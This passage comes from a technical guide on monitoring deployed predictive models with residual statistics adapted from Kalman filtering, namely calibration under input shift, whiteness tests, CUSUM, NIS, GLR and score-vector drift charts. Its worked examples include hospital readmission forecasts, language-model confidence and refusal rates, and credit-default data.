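The forecast of 0.5 is calibrated for the original traffic because half the cases with that forecast have the outcome. Calibration requires only that the bias average zero among cases with the same forecast, so errors in different groups can cancel. When the mix of groups changes, the errors no longer cancel.

Let w(x) be the density ratio, which is the density of input x in the new traffic divided by its density in the old. The new mean residual is the average of w(x)·b(x) over the old traffic. In the example, w is 1.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, so the new mean is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.03, as before. If the old mean was zero, the new one is zero exactly when w and b are uncorrelated in the old traffic.

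A forecaster can aim for this without knowing the shift in advance. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, and the weaker condition of multi-accuracy requires them only to be right on average in each group. *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes the resulting property, universal adaptability, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022. It means that the average forecast has only a small bias under any input shift from a broad class. According to *HappyMap* (2023), multi-accuracy is sufficient if the chosen class of groups and weightings contains the density ratio. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a related result for multicalibration when the class can approximate the ratio well. In the two-group example, correcting each group separately would protect the monitor against any change in their shares, but not against a change in the kinds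 of case within group A.

The same property keeps the residuals uncorrelated. During a run of cases from group A, the next case will probably come from group A too, so the run amounts to a temporary input shift. If the forecasts are right on average under every such shift, past cases can't be used to predict the next residual.

This protection does not extend to concept shifts, which is useful because the monitor is meant to detect them. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that robustness to a concept shift requires groups defined by outcomes as well as inputs. With groups defined by inputs alone, the home-care closure would still move the mean residual.

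Individual calibration is the strictest condition, because it requires correct forecasts for each input. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) points out that an individually calibrated model stays so when the inputs shift, whereas a model calibrated only on average may not.

### Accurate on old inputs, biased on new ones

A model's average error on past inputs is a poor guide to its bias on inputs that were rare or absent. Suppose the true mean of an outcome is x² and past values of x were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line through these data is x − 1/6, and its average error is zero. If x later stays between 0.9 and 1, the line is too low by 0.12 on average. More of the old data would not help, because no straight line can follow the curve everywhere and the best-fitting line depends on where the inputs are. *Double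 Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) explains that this is why input shifts are a serious problem for misspecified models, those that cannot represent the true relation. In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed giving more weight to training cases that resemble the new inputs, but a modeller can do this only after learning what the new inputs look like.

A more flexible model may not solve the problem. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that if the model can represent the true relation, ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting on the old data achieves the best possible worst-case performance on the new inputs. The paper argues that large modern models come close to meeting this condition. But the best possible performance may still be poor. For example, two flexible models can make the same forecasts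 for every adult patient and very different ones for children, and data on adults cannot show which is right.

A small average error on old inputs can also hide a large error on a rare kind of input. If 1 per cent of past cases had a bias of 0.3, they shifted the mean residual by only 0.003. If their share rises to 30 per cent, they shift it by 0.09. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that this amplification is unavoidable when the only guarantee is a small average error on the old inputs. A guarantee that the error is small for every input would prevent it, but data alone cannot provide that guarantee for inputs that have never occurred.

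Language models have the same weakness when they forecast whether their own answers are correct. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) examined answers that models gave with 90 to 100 per cent confidence. A correction that was right on average still left the confidence wrong for individual topics such as nutrition and computer security. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that calibration differed systematically between English and other languages, across eight model families and more than 100 languages. So a shift in users' topics or languages would probably change the mean residual of these forecasts.

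Efforts to make confidence forecasts carry over to new tasks have had mixed results:

- *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes, small predictors that read a model's internal activations. They coped reasonably well with new datasets from a familiar field, but not consistently with a change of field, for example from factual questions to mathematics.
- *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared two versions of one method. The version based on token probabilities did well on familiar data, but after a shift between mathematics datasets it was worse than the raw token probabilities. The other version was more robust, with a calibration error of 0.08 after a change of language, against 0.14 for the raw probabilities.
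- *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on general-knowledge and science questions. Their confidence matched their accuracy better than that of competing methods, but clear errors remained.

These trials measured calibration, not whiteness. But a forecast that is miscalibrated on new tasks must be biased on some of them, so an operator cannot assume that b stays at zero.

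### How a filter handles a known input

Filters also have inputs, and comparing them with deployed models shows which changes a monitor should ignore. For example, the water tank might have a heater that adds 1 degree between readings when it is on. If the filter receives the heater's switch position and adds 1 degree to its prediction whenever the switch is on, the innovations are the same as when the heater is off.

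The cancellation depends on the filter's model of the heater. If the model has the heater adding only 0.8 degrees per reading, 0.2 degrees per reading remain unexplained. With a gain of one half, the mean innovation approaches 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 degrees, or 0.2 standard deviations, while the heater is on. This mean corresponds to b(x) in the classifier. If the heater stays on for long periods, the innovations also become correlated, as they did in the runs from groups A and B.

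If the heater burns out while its switch is on, the filter keeps adding a degree of warming that doesn't occur, and the mean innovation approaches −2. Basseville and Nikiforov represent such a complete actuator failure as an extra input that exactly cancels the known one. They also show that an unmodelled input added to a linear system shifts the mean of the innovations but leaves their covariance unchanged. The burnt-out heater corresponds to a concept shift because the input is the same but its effect has changed.

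When an aircraft begins to turn, the tracking filter does not receive the pilot's control inputs, so the turn appears in the innovations. Manoeuvre tests are meant to detect this. The closure of the hospital's home-care service is like a manoeuvre, because the patient records do not include it. A winter change in the mix of patients is more like switching on the heater, because the classifier receives the new inputs and should account for them.

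Some unmodelled inputs are present all the time. When these are random disturbances correlated over time, they make the innovations of a standard filter correlated too. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (Almuhaihi and Bernstein, 2026) describes a filter that learns a model of this correlation, adjusting it until the innovations are as close to white as possible. On a simulated pendulum, it performed about as well as a filter that had the true model from the start. An operator could use the same idea to improve a predictor during the reference period, before freezing it.

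### Overlapping forecasts and feedback

Residuals can be correlated even when every forecast is as good as possible. The proof that they are uncorrelated assumed that the forecaster knew the earlier outcomes, but the hospital waits 30 days for each one. An outbreak of influenza next week may bring back patients who went home today and others who went home ten days ago, and neither forecast could have allowed for it. With 20 patients going home each day, this delay can correlate the residuals of patients up to about 600 places apart. The proof still applies to patients who went home more than 30 days apart.

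In the tank filter with K = 0.5, successive two-step forecast errors have a correlation of 0.4. The error of a forecast two readings ahead is eₜ₊₂ + K·eₜ₊₁, where the e's are the ordinary innovations and K·eₜ₊₁ is the correction the next reading would have made to the estimate. The following two-step error is eₜ₊₃ + K·eₜ₊₂. Both contain eₜ₊₂, so their correlation is K/(1 + K²) = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Errors two readings apart share no innovation, so they are uncorrelated. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) shows more generally that, for stationary series, the errors of optimal linear forecasts h steps ahead are correlated over at most h − 1 steps. Correlation is therefore a sign of a fault only at lags of h steps or more.

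The hospital could avoid the overlap by forecasting each day how likely each patient still at home is to return the next day. It would add each day's residuals together, because patients at home on the same day share the same influences.

If the hospital instead updates each patient's 30-day forecast daily, the revisions provide an early check. If a forecast already uses all available information, its revisions should average zero, whatever the earlier forecasts were. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) connects this martingale property to calibration and proposes a test for it. Checking the revisions alone is not enough, because a forecast that never changes would pass this check. The test also has to allow the size of revisions to vary over time. In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021), a standard regression wrongly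 indicated that past revisions helped predict later ones, because their variance was not constant.

Feedback from users enters through the term Cov(eₜ, b(xₜ₊ₖ)). Suppose half of all refused users rephrase their request and try again, and the language model refuses 50 per cent of these second attempts while the predictor predicts 30 per cent. The next residual in the conversation then averages 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 after a refusal, and zero after an answer if the predictor is right about other requests. The residuals are now correlated although the model has not changed. If the predictor were also right about second attempts, the feedback would not make the residuals correlated, because it would affect only which inputs arrive.

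A forecast can also change the outcome. If nurses visit every patient with a forecast of 20 per cent and reduce the actual risk to 12 per cent, the mean residual for these patients is −0.08. The visits bias the monitor unless the classifier's training data already included them and they continue in the same way.

### Checking the residuals before deployment

An operator can test in advance whether the residuals are white, using data from a reference period that played no part in fitting the predictor. Three checks are useful, and they need very different amounts of data.

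The operator groups cases by topic, language, type of customer or range of forecasts, and averages the residuals in each group. In the two-group example, 400 cases from group A have a mean residual of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025, so the bias shows up at two standard errors. Detecting it from the correlation between neighbouring residuals took about 100 times as many cases. Finding a bias of 0.02 takes about 2,500 cases per group. With 50 groups, two or three will exceed two standard errors by chance, so it is worth taking a second sample from a suspicious group before changing the forecasts.

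**A Ljung–Box test.** This test combines the estimated correlations ρ̂ₖ at distances of 1 to M cases:

Q = n(n + 2)·Σ ρ̂ₖ²/(n − k).

If the residuals are independent, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with M degrees of freedom. With 10,000 residuals from the two-group example, the correlation at distance 1 is only one standard error from zero. But Q for 20 distances averages about 36, above the 5 per cent limit of 31.4, so the test would detect the problem more than half the time.

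The residuals should be standardised first. Shao (2018), in *Testing for White Noise Under Unknown Dependence*, reviews evidence that the closely related Box–Pierce test can mislead when a series is uncorrelated but not independent, for example because its variance changes. If the hospital's two groups arrive equally often and in long runs, and every forecast is correct, periods of high variance make the estimated correlation between neighbouring raw residuals about 14 per cent more variable than the test assumes. A nominal 5 per cent test then rejects about 8.5 per cent of the time. Standardising with the correct probabilities removes this error. If the variances are uncertain, an alternative is to use Shao's result that the usual limits become valid under weak dependence if the number of distances grows at a suitable rate with the sample size.

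The sign of the correlation can help find the cause. *Physics-Informed Drift Diagnosis for Laser-Plasma Accelerator Operations* (2026) treats repeated positive correlation between neighbouring innovations as a sign of drift, and repeated negative correlation as a sign that the filter over-corrects. It requires several consecutive windows to show the same pattern. The windows must not overlap, because overlapping windows share data and produced far too many false alarms.

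**The variance of block sums.** The operator divides the residuals into blocks of equal length, adds up each block, and compares the variance of these sums with the value for white residuals, which is the block length times the variance of one residual. This check measures directly what matters for a CUSUM. In the two-group example the ratios are:

| Block length | Variance of block sums relative to white residuals |
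|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.78 |
| Very long | 2.98 |

With 10,000 residuals there are 100 blocks of 100, and for white residuals the ratio has a standard error of about 0.14. A ratio of 1.72 is therefore about five standard errors above the expected value of 1. The operator can run this check without knowing which groups cause the problem, but it is worth trying several block lengths because blocks of 10 would have missed it.

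All three checks are designed to be run once on a fixed sample. An operator who repeats them every day and stops at the first failure will eventually reject a good predictor. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) develops alternatives that remain valid when repeated.

### What a pass does not prove

Residuals can pass every test for correlation while b is far from zero. If cases from groups A and B arrive in random order instead of in runs, the residuals of the constant forecast behave exactly like independent tosses of a fair coin, so no test on the residuals alone could find a fault. A move to 80 per cent group A would still shift their mean by 0.03. Before that move, the bias could be found only by computing the mean residual for each group.

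A common engineering procedure, described in *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011), subtracts the mean from the residuals and then requires every estimated correlation to lie within ±2.17/√n, which is ±0.136 for 256 residuals. The book suggests ±0.15 as a simple working limit. Subtracting the mean removes any constant bias before the test, so the operator has to check the mean separately. The 0.15 limit is suitable for finding a simple model that is good enough to control a machine, but it is too loose for a CUSUM, where a correlation 15 times smaller (0.0099) is damaging.

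Different correlations can also cancel within a single test statistic. In *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Cini, Marisca and colleagues (2023) tested forecasts for a network of simulated sensors with a statistic that should be roughly standard normal if the residuals are uncorrelated. One neural network passed easily with a combined value of 0.5, but only because a value of 10.8 for correlation over time had offset a value of −10.1 for correlation between neighbouring sensors. The neural network's average error was 0.544, when the best possible was 0.319. An operator who monitors several products or regions should therefore test correlation over time separately from correlation between products or regions.

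Uncorrelated residuals can still be predictable. Shao gives the example uₜ = εₜ + β·εₜ₋₁·εₜ₋₂, where the ε's are independent with mean zero. The series is white, but anyone who knows the last two ε's can predict part of the next value from their product. It is therefore not a martingale difference sequence, and a Ljung–Box test cannot reliably detect this. An operator can look for such patterns by training a flexible model to predict the residuals from past inputs and residuals, then testing its predictions on new data.

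The main limitation of the checks is that they cover only inputs that have occurred. Landau and colleagues recommend validating a model on a different input sequence from the one used to fit it. The operator of a deployed model can do something similar by leaving out one language, topic or month when fitting the predictor, then measuring the mean residual on the omitted cases. Reweighting the reference data with the density ratio w shows the effect of a particular change in the mix of inputs. Neither method can rule out a bias on inputs of an entirely new kind.

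When a check fails, the best repair is to correct the forecasts for the affected groups, because this removes both the correlation and the sensitivity to input shifts. If the cause remains unknown, the operator can model the correlation instead. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) compared ways of handling correlation on three network-traffic datasets. A detector that included the correlation in its likelihood found more changes than one that whitened the data and then assumed independence, and its delays were similar or shorter on the changes that both found. A detector that ignored the correlation needed a stricter threshold to control false alarms, so it missed more of the small changes.

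## Which filter statistics carry over

Once the residuals have passed their checks on reference data, the operator needs a statistic that turns them into an alarm. Tracking engineers have several, but these rely on filter properties that a deployed model may lack. A filter's innovations usually follow a bell curve, whereas the residual of a yes-or-no forecast can take only two values. A filter also keeps updating its predictions, which is a disadvantage for monitoring.

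### The CUSUM of standardised residuals

Page's sum, Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), requires residuals with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation until something changes. A frozen predictor that is right for every kind of input produces such residuals, so the statistic carries over, and it detects some faults better than it would in a filter.

If a sensor suddenly starts to read too high by two standard deviations of the innovation, a filter with a gain of 0.2 moves its estimate a fifth of the remaining distance towards the false level with each reading. The mean innovation j readings after the first faulty one is therefore 2(0.8)ʲ standard deviations. The table shows the path a CUSUM with k = 0.5 would take if every residual equalled its mean.

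| Faulty reading | Mean innovation, gain 0.2 | Sum, gain 0.2 | Sum, frozen predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 3.38 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 3.90 | 6.00 (alarm) |
| 5 | 0.82 | 4.22 | |
| 6 | 0.66 | 4.38 | |
| 7 | 0.52 | 4.40 | |
| 8 | 0.42 | 4.32 | |

With a threshold of h = 5, the frozen predictor leads to an alarm at the fourth reading, but the filter's sum peaks at 4.4 and then falls. Noise will often push the filter's sum over the threshold anyway, because the noise in a sum of seven residuals has a standard deviation of 2.6. But if no alarm comes during these first readings, the fault will probably go undetected.

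Slow faults are even harder to detect. If the sensor drifts by 0.05 standard deviations per reading, the filter's mean innovation settles at 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. This is below the allowance, so the sum has no upward trend, even though the sensor is off by five standard deviations after 100 readings. With a frozen predictor, the sum's expected path crosses the threshold at the 24th reading. Basseville and Nikiforov cite navigation as a case where small sensor faults matter, because the system adds up the readings and their errors build into a serious position error.

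An operator can build such a filter by accident. If the operator compares each day's refusal rate with an exponentially weighted average of earlier days, with a weight of 0.2 on the newest, the residuals are the same as those from a filter with a gain of 0.2. The same fading occurs if the operator runs a Kalman filter on a regression model's errors and applies the CUSUM to the filter's innovations. The filter can remove harmless slow variation, but the operator should also chart the errors against a fixed reference. If each alarm leads to a newly trained model, the old one is worth keeping too, because comparing the two can help find the cause.

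Rare events cause a different problem. With an allowance of k = 0.5 and a threshold of h = 5, a single event raises an alarm at any forecast below about 3.2 per cent. At a forecast of 1 per cent, for example, an event has a standardised residual of 9.95 and lifts the sum from zero to 9.45. For a fraud detector that forecasts 1 per cent for every payment, the chart would raise a false alarm every 100 payments on average, compared with every 465 observations for normally distributed residuals. The lower sum would never raise an alarm, even if fraud stopped completely, because each honest payment adds only 0.10 to it and the allowance subtracts 0.50. The operator needs a much smaller allowance and a threshold computed for the actual distribution of the residuals.

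### NIS and its chi-square limits

The normalised innovation squared (NIS) for one measurement is e²/S, the square of the standardised residual. For m measurements taken together, it is νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the vector of innovations and S is its predicted covariance matrix. If the innovations are Gaussian and S is correct, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, which has mean m and variance 2m. Engineers compare single values with a limit, such as 3.84 for one measurement at the 5 per cent level, or compare the average of many values with m. An average above m suggests that the filter underestimates its uncertainty, and an average below m suggests the opposite.

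These limits can work very well. Gustafsson tested a small motion sensor whose measurement errors closely fitted a bell curve. In theory, the sum of squared residuals over a window of ten readings should follow a chi-square distribution with 26 degrees of freedom, and on fault-free data it did.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the squared standardised residual is (1 − p)/p if the event happens and p/(1 − p) if it does not. Its mean is 1, the same as for chi-square, because z has mean 0 and variance 1. With v = p(1 − p), the mean of its square is ((1 − p)³ + p³)/v = (1 − 3v)/v. Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance:

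(1 − 3v)/v − 1 = (1 − 4v)/v.

| Forecast | z² if the event happens | z² if it does not | Variance of z² | Share of values above 3.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 20% |
| 5% | 19 | 0.05 | 17.1 | 5% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.01 | 97.0 | 1% |
| (chi-square) | | | 2 | 5% |

At a forecast of 20 per cent, the variance is nearly right, but the test still rejects four times as often as it should. At a forecast of 5 per cent, the rejection rate is right by coincidence, because the test rejects whenever a patient comes back.

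The chi-square limits remain invalid even when z² is averaged over many cases. In the hospital, where the forecast is 5 per cent for 80 per cent of patients and 20 per cent for the rest, the variance of z² averages 14.1. Over 1,000 patients, the mean of z² therefore has a standard deviation of 0.119, compared with 0.045 under the chi-square distribution. A nominal 5 per cent test would reject correct forecasts about 46 per cent of the time.

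Adjusting the limits would fix the false alarms, but the square still adds nothing to the residual itself. Because y can only be 0 or 1,

(y − p)² = v + (1 − 2p)(y − p), and so z² = 1 + z·(1 − 2p)/√v.

The normalised innovation squared (NIS) of a binary outcome equals 1 plus the ordinary residual times a factor that depends on the forecast p. The factor is zero at p = 0.5, so the NIS there would stay at exactly 1 even if the true rate rose to 90 per cent. The factor is positive below 0.5 and negative above it, so underestimating risk raises the average NIS at low forecasts and lowers it at high ones, and the two effects can cancel.

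The chi-square limits become usable again if the operator adds up the residuals before squaring. For a batch of cases, the statistic is

X² = (Σ(y − p))²/Σv,

which approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom if the batch contains enough expected events. One day's 20 patients are too few, with only 1.6 expected readmissions. In a week, 140 patients have 11.2 expected readmissions with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the 5 per cent limit corresponds to 18 or more readmissions, or 5 or fewer. For several groups of patients, the operator can add up their X² values and use one degree of freedom per group. The price is that the monitor can react only once a week.

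When a numerical outcome has a full forecast distribution F, the operator doesn't need batches and can instead convert u = F(y) to a normal score and square it. If the forecasts are correct, the squared score follows a chi-square distribution exactly.

Token surprise behaves much like a yes-or-no outcome. If the reference model gives one token a probability of 99 per cent and another 1 per cent, the squared standardised residual again has a variance of 97. Such near-certain tokens are common in a chat model's own answers. Summing the residuals before squaring helps here too, lowering the variance to 2.95 for 100 such tokens and 2.1 for 1,000. NIS limits are therefore reasonable for long responses or batches of short ones.

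### Discarded measurements and missing labels

Many trackers discard measurements far from the prediction, on the assumption that they come from another object or a faulty reading. Engineers call this gating. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* shows that it lowers the average NIS of the accepted measurements even when the filter's model is perfect. For two measurements and a gate that accepts a fraction P of them, the average is

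2·(1 + (1 − P)·ln(1 − P)/P).

With P = 0.95, the average is 1.685 instead of 2. If two candidates pass the gate and the tracker uses the nearer one, the average drops to 0.91.

In the paper's simulation of 1,200 tracks of 120 steps each, the filter adjusted its own noise setting to bring the average NIS to 2. The setting ended at 0.80 times the true value, which narrows the gate and makes the filter reject more valid measurements. Dividing each accepted NIS by 0.842 (1.685/2) corrected the average, and the setting then ended at 1.04 times the true value. The average position error was also smaller with the correction, 4.1 instead of 4.9, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

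Gating is worse for a change detector, because it removes evidence of the fault. Suppose the mean of a standardised residual shifts by two standard deviations, but the operator discards values outside ±1.96. About half the residuals disappear, and the rest have a mean of only 1.18. A monitor should use the residuals from before the gate, or at least count how many the gate rejects.

The equivalent for a deployed model is selective labelling, where the chance of learning an outcome depends on the outcome itself. For example, the hospital's data-cleaning software might set aside every readmission among patients with a 5 per cent forecast as a possible recording error, and a quarter of these records might never be restored. The recorded readmission rate for these patients then falls to 3.8 per cent and the mean of z² to 0.77. The forecasts look too high and the outcomes look less surprising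 than they should, although neither the patients nor the classifier has changed.

Selection can also push the residual upwards. If a language model gives wrong answers to 10 per cent of questions, and raters review half of the wrong answers because users complain about them, but only 5 per cent of the right ones, then 53 per cent of the reviewed answers are wrong. A change in how readily users complain would look like a change in the model.

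Selection by forecast alone is less harmful. A bank that lends only to applicants with a low forecast risk never learns whether the others would have repaid, but its borrowers' residuals still average zero if their forecasts are right. If loan officers also reject people for reasons missing from the data, the borrowers will probably default less often than forecast. Random labelling, as in the trials by Csillag and colleagues, avoids this bias because the operator sets the probability that each case is labelled and can correct for it. A fixed correction like the 0.842 for gating requires knowing the selection rule exactly, which is rarely possible when people decide what to review.

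### Squared residuals in a CUSUM

Gustafsson applies the CUSUM to the size of the residual r:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + (rₜ² − E(rₜ²))/Var(rₜ²) − ν),

where E and Var are the mean and variance of the square in normal operation, and ν is an allowance. For a standardised Gaussian residual the fraction is (z² − 1)/2. The sum rises when the residuals become larger in either direction, so it detects changes of spread that leave the mean at zero. If the variance of a forecast error doubles, z² averages 2 instead of 1, while a CUSUM on z has no upward trend.

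Squaring z loses information about small shifts in its mean. A shift of half a standard deviation raises the mean of z² by 0.25, which is only 0.18 of the standard deviation of z². Detecting the shift therefore takes about eight times as many observations with z² as with z.

This statistic carries over to numerical outcomes such as length of stay, but the operator should standardise each residual first. The average of the hospital's raw squares, (y − p)², would rise in a winter with more high-risk patients, even with perfect forecasts. This average is the Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, so a chart of it would raise a false alarm too.

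The formula fails for yes-or-no outcomes, and an ordinary CUSUM is better in every case. With the mean and variance derived above, the fraction simplifies to (y − p)/(1 − 2p), which is almost the raw residual when p is low. It becomes extremely large near p = 0.5 and has the wrong sign above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the unsimplified fraction is 0/0.

### Running autocorrelation as an alarm

Correlated innovations in a filter suggest that its gain is wrong, so an engineer can track the average of zₜ·zₜ₋₁ over a recent window and raise an alarm when it moves away from zero. When the tank filter's gain is set at 0.2 instead of 0.5, successive innovations have a correlation of 0.4, which reaches two standard errors after 25 readings.

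A frozen predictor has no gain that could be set wrongly, and a fault has only a weak effect on the average product of residuals at different times. If the mean residual shifts by δ, the average product shifts by δ². For δ = 0.1, the shift in the mean reaches two standard errors after 400 observations, but the shift in the average product takes 40,000. If the operator first subtracts the window's mean, as the usual correlation formula does, a constant shift has no effect.

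Autocorrelation also responds to harmless changes. The classifier with opposite errors in groups A and B had correlated residuals only when cases from the same group arrived in runs, so a new schedule for processing cases could set off the alarm. Autocorrelation is useful for testing a predictor before deployment, or for monitoring one that keeps updating, but it is a poor alarm for a fixed model.

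### The generalised likelihood ratio

A CUSUM needs a guess at the size of the change. In 1976 Alan Willsky and Harold Jones proposed a method for Kalman filters that estimates both the size and the starting time from the innovations. It uses the fault's signature, which is the pattern that a fault of size 1 leaves in the mean innovations. For the sensor fault above, the signature is g = 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. For each possible starting time s, the best-fitting size and the resulting log-likelihood ratio are

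b̂ = Σ gⱼ₋ₛzⱼ / Σ gⱼ₋ₛ² and ℓ(s) = (Σ gⱼ₋ₛzⱼ)² / (2Σ gⱼ₋ₛ²),

with both sums running from s to the present. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) is the largest ℓ(s) over all starting times in a recent window. An alarm comes with an estimate of when the fault began and how large it is.

Knowing the signature helps only a little once the fault has faded from the innovations. The squares of the signature add up to 2.78 however long the engineer waits, so the expected signal from an offset of 2 never exceeds 2 × √2.78 = 3.3 standard deviations. A plain sum of innovations reaches 3.0 at best. With a frozen predictor, a sudden change has the signature 1, 1, 1 and so on, so the same offset gives a signal of 4 standard deviations after four observations and 6 after nine.

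According to Gustafsson, the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test leads to the same algorithm as the standard parity-space test, which combines the measurements in a window so that the result is zero on average when there is no fault. He also describes simulations of an electric motor with occasional very large noise values, in which a GLR test based on the actual noise distribution detected faults substantially better than one that assumed Gaussian noise.

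For rare yes-or-no outcomes, the Gaussian formula is badly wrong. Suppose 100 patients each have a forecast of 1 per cent and four of them are readmitted. The Gaussian version gives ℓ = 3²/(2 × 0.99) = 4.5. The correct version uses the probabilities of the outcomes:

4·ln(0.04/0.01) + 96·ln(0.96/0.99) = 2.6.

The Gaussian formula therefore overstates the likelihood ratio by a factor of about seven. With the correct probabilities, the GLR carries over to a deployed model. But the operator has to repeat the calculation for every possible starting time, and searching over so many increases the risk of a false alarm.

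### The likelihood-ratio CUSUM

If the operator can specify what a harmful change would look like, a simpler statistic is available:

Lₜ = max(0, Lₜ₋₁ + log(f₁(yₜ)/f₀(yₜ))),

where f₀ and f₁ are the probabilities (or densities) of the outcome before and after the change. For Gaussian residuals this is Page's sum, rescaled. For yes-or-no outcomes, one way to describe a harmful change is that it multiplies the odds of the event, p/(1 − p), by a factor R. The term to add is then

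y·ln R − ln(1 − p + R·p).

With R = 2, the terms are:

| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.51 | −0.18 |
| 5% | +0.64 | −0.05 |
| 1% | +0.68 | −0.01 |

No single outcome can add more than ln 2 = 0.69, which prevents the huge jumps seen with the standardised residual. The ln(1 − p + R·p) term replaces a separate allowance and adapts to each forecast. When the home-care service closes and the risk in the smaller group rises from 20 to 42.5 per cent, the average term for that group changes from −0.04 to +0.11. A second sum with R = 0.5 detects falling risks.

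The same statistic can detect a specific change to a language model. Suppose an operator has copies of a model and its compressed version, and suspects that the supplier might switch to the compressed one. Each token then adds log(q(token)/p(token)) to the sum, where p comes from the original model and q from the compressed one. In the earlier three-token example, the mean surprise residual stayed at zero when the model came to assign B a higher probability than C. The sum for this change falls by an average of 0.112 per token before the switch and rises by 0.096 after it. However, the test may miss a change that does not resemble q.

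Tracking engineers have the same difficulty with aircraft, because they do not know how sharply a pilot will turn. Ru, Jilkov and colleagues (2009), in *Detection of target maneuver onset*, simulated six established manoeuvre detectors:

- a chi-square test on the innovations;
- a chi-square test on the estimated acceleration;
- a significance test on the estimated acceleration;
- the GLR;
- a CUSUM;
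- a marginalised likelihood ratio, which averages over the possible changes instead of picking the best-fitting one.

They then added two detectors of their own, which average the likelihood ratio over the accelerations that are typical of such targets. One accumulates evidence like a CUSUM. The other follows a method of the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, which updates the odds that a change has already occurred. If ρ is the chance of a change at each step, the new odds are

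Oₜ = (Oₜ₋₁ + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × (likelihood ratio of the new observation).

Both new detectors improved on the traditional ones in the simulations. Ru (2005) adds in *Adaptive Estimation and Detection Techniques with Applications* that the traditional methods need more computing because they process the measurements in batches.

This averaging carries over easily. Suppose 100 patients each have a forecast readmission risk of 20 per cent, and 35 are readmitted. The log-likelihood ratio is 6.0 for R = 2 but only 1.5 for R = 4, so a bad guess at R would lose most of the evidence. Averaging the likelihood ratios for R = 1.5, 2 and 4 with equal weights, and then taking the log, gives 5.2. The GLR, which uses the R that best fits the data, gives 6.1. The operator averages the likelihood ratios for the whole stretch since the suspected change, because a single change has the same size throughout.

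The advantage that Ru and colleagues found came from knowing how aircraft usually manoeuvre. A hospital may have records of how much its risks have shifted, but an operator of a hosted language model will seldom have seen enough updates to know their typical size. Without that knowledge, a wide range of values for R is safer.

### Score vectors

All the statistics so far can miss a change that raises some forecasts' errors and lowers others. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, monitor a separate residual for each parameter of the model. The score vector is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters θ:

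s = ∇ log P(y | x; θ).

For logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, this is s = (y − p)·x, the residual multiplied by each input. The intercept has an input of 1, so its component is the plain residual. If the model is correct, every component has mean zero whatever the input values, and a small change in any parameter moves the vector's mean away from zero.

Suppose the risk in the hospital's smaller group rises from 20 to 28 per cent while the risk in the larger group falls from 5 to 3 per cent. The overall readmission rate stays at 8 per cent, so the mean residual stays at zero. A chart of the error rate would also miss the change, because the classifier predicts "no readmission" for everyone and is wrong 8 per cent of the time before and after. But if one input is 1 for the smaller group and 0 for the larger, its score component now averages 0.016, or 0.09 standard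 deviations. That average reaches two standard errors after about 500 patients, or 25 days.

The intercept's component is still zero here although the risk in the larger group has fallen, so the scores do not show directly which parameter has changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the mean score by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. For logistic regression, that matrix is the average of p(1 − p)·x·xᵀ. Here, this gives estimated changes of −0.42 in the intercept and +0.92 in the effect of belonging to the smaller group, compared with true changes of −0.53 and +0.97.

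To combine all the components into one chart, they use an exponentially weighted average, mₜ = λsₜ + (1 − λ)mₜ₋₁, and compute

T² = (mₜ − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (mₜ − s̄),

where s̄ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the scores in normal operation. T² has the same form as the NIS, but they do not rely on chi-square limits. They set the alarm level at a high quantile of the T² values on data that played no part in fitting the model.

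Their main trial used records of 196,587 credit-card customers from 2003 to 2008, of whom 1.8 per cent defaulted within nine months. They fitted a logistic regression and a small neural network to data from 2003 to 2005, set the alarm levels on 2006, and monitored from January 2007 to August 2008. With λ = 0.001, the average covered roughly the last 1,000 customers, or about a week of data. For the logistic regression, the score chart gave consistent alarms from about March 2007, while a chart of classification errors did not do so until about January 2008. The neural network gave very similar results.

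The individual charts showed the same kind of cancellation as the hospital example. The intercept's component, which is the plain residual with defaults given extra weight, had no visible trend. Once multiplied by the inverse information matrix, it rose steadily, which meant that customers with the same records had become more likely to default. The weight on an older credit score fell over the same period.

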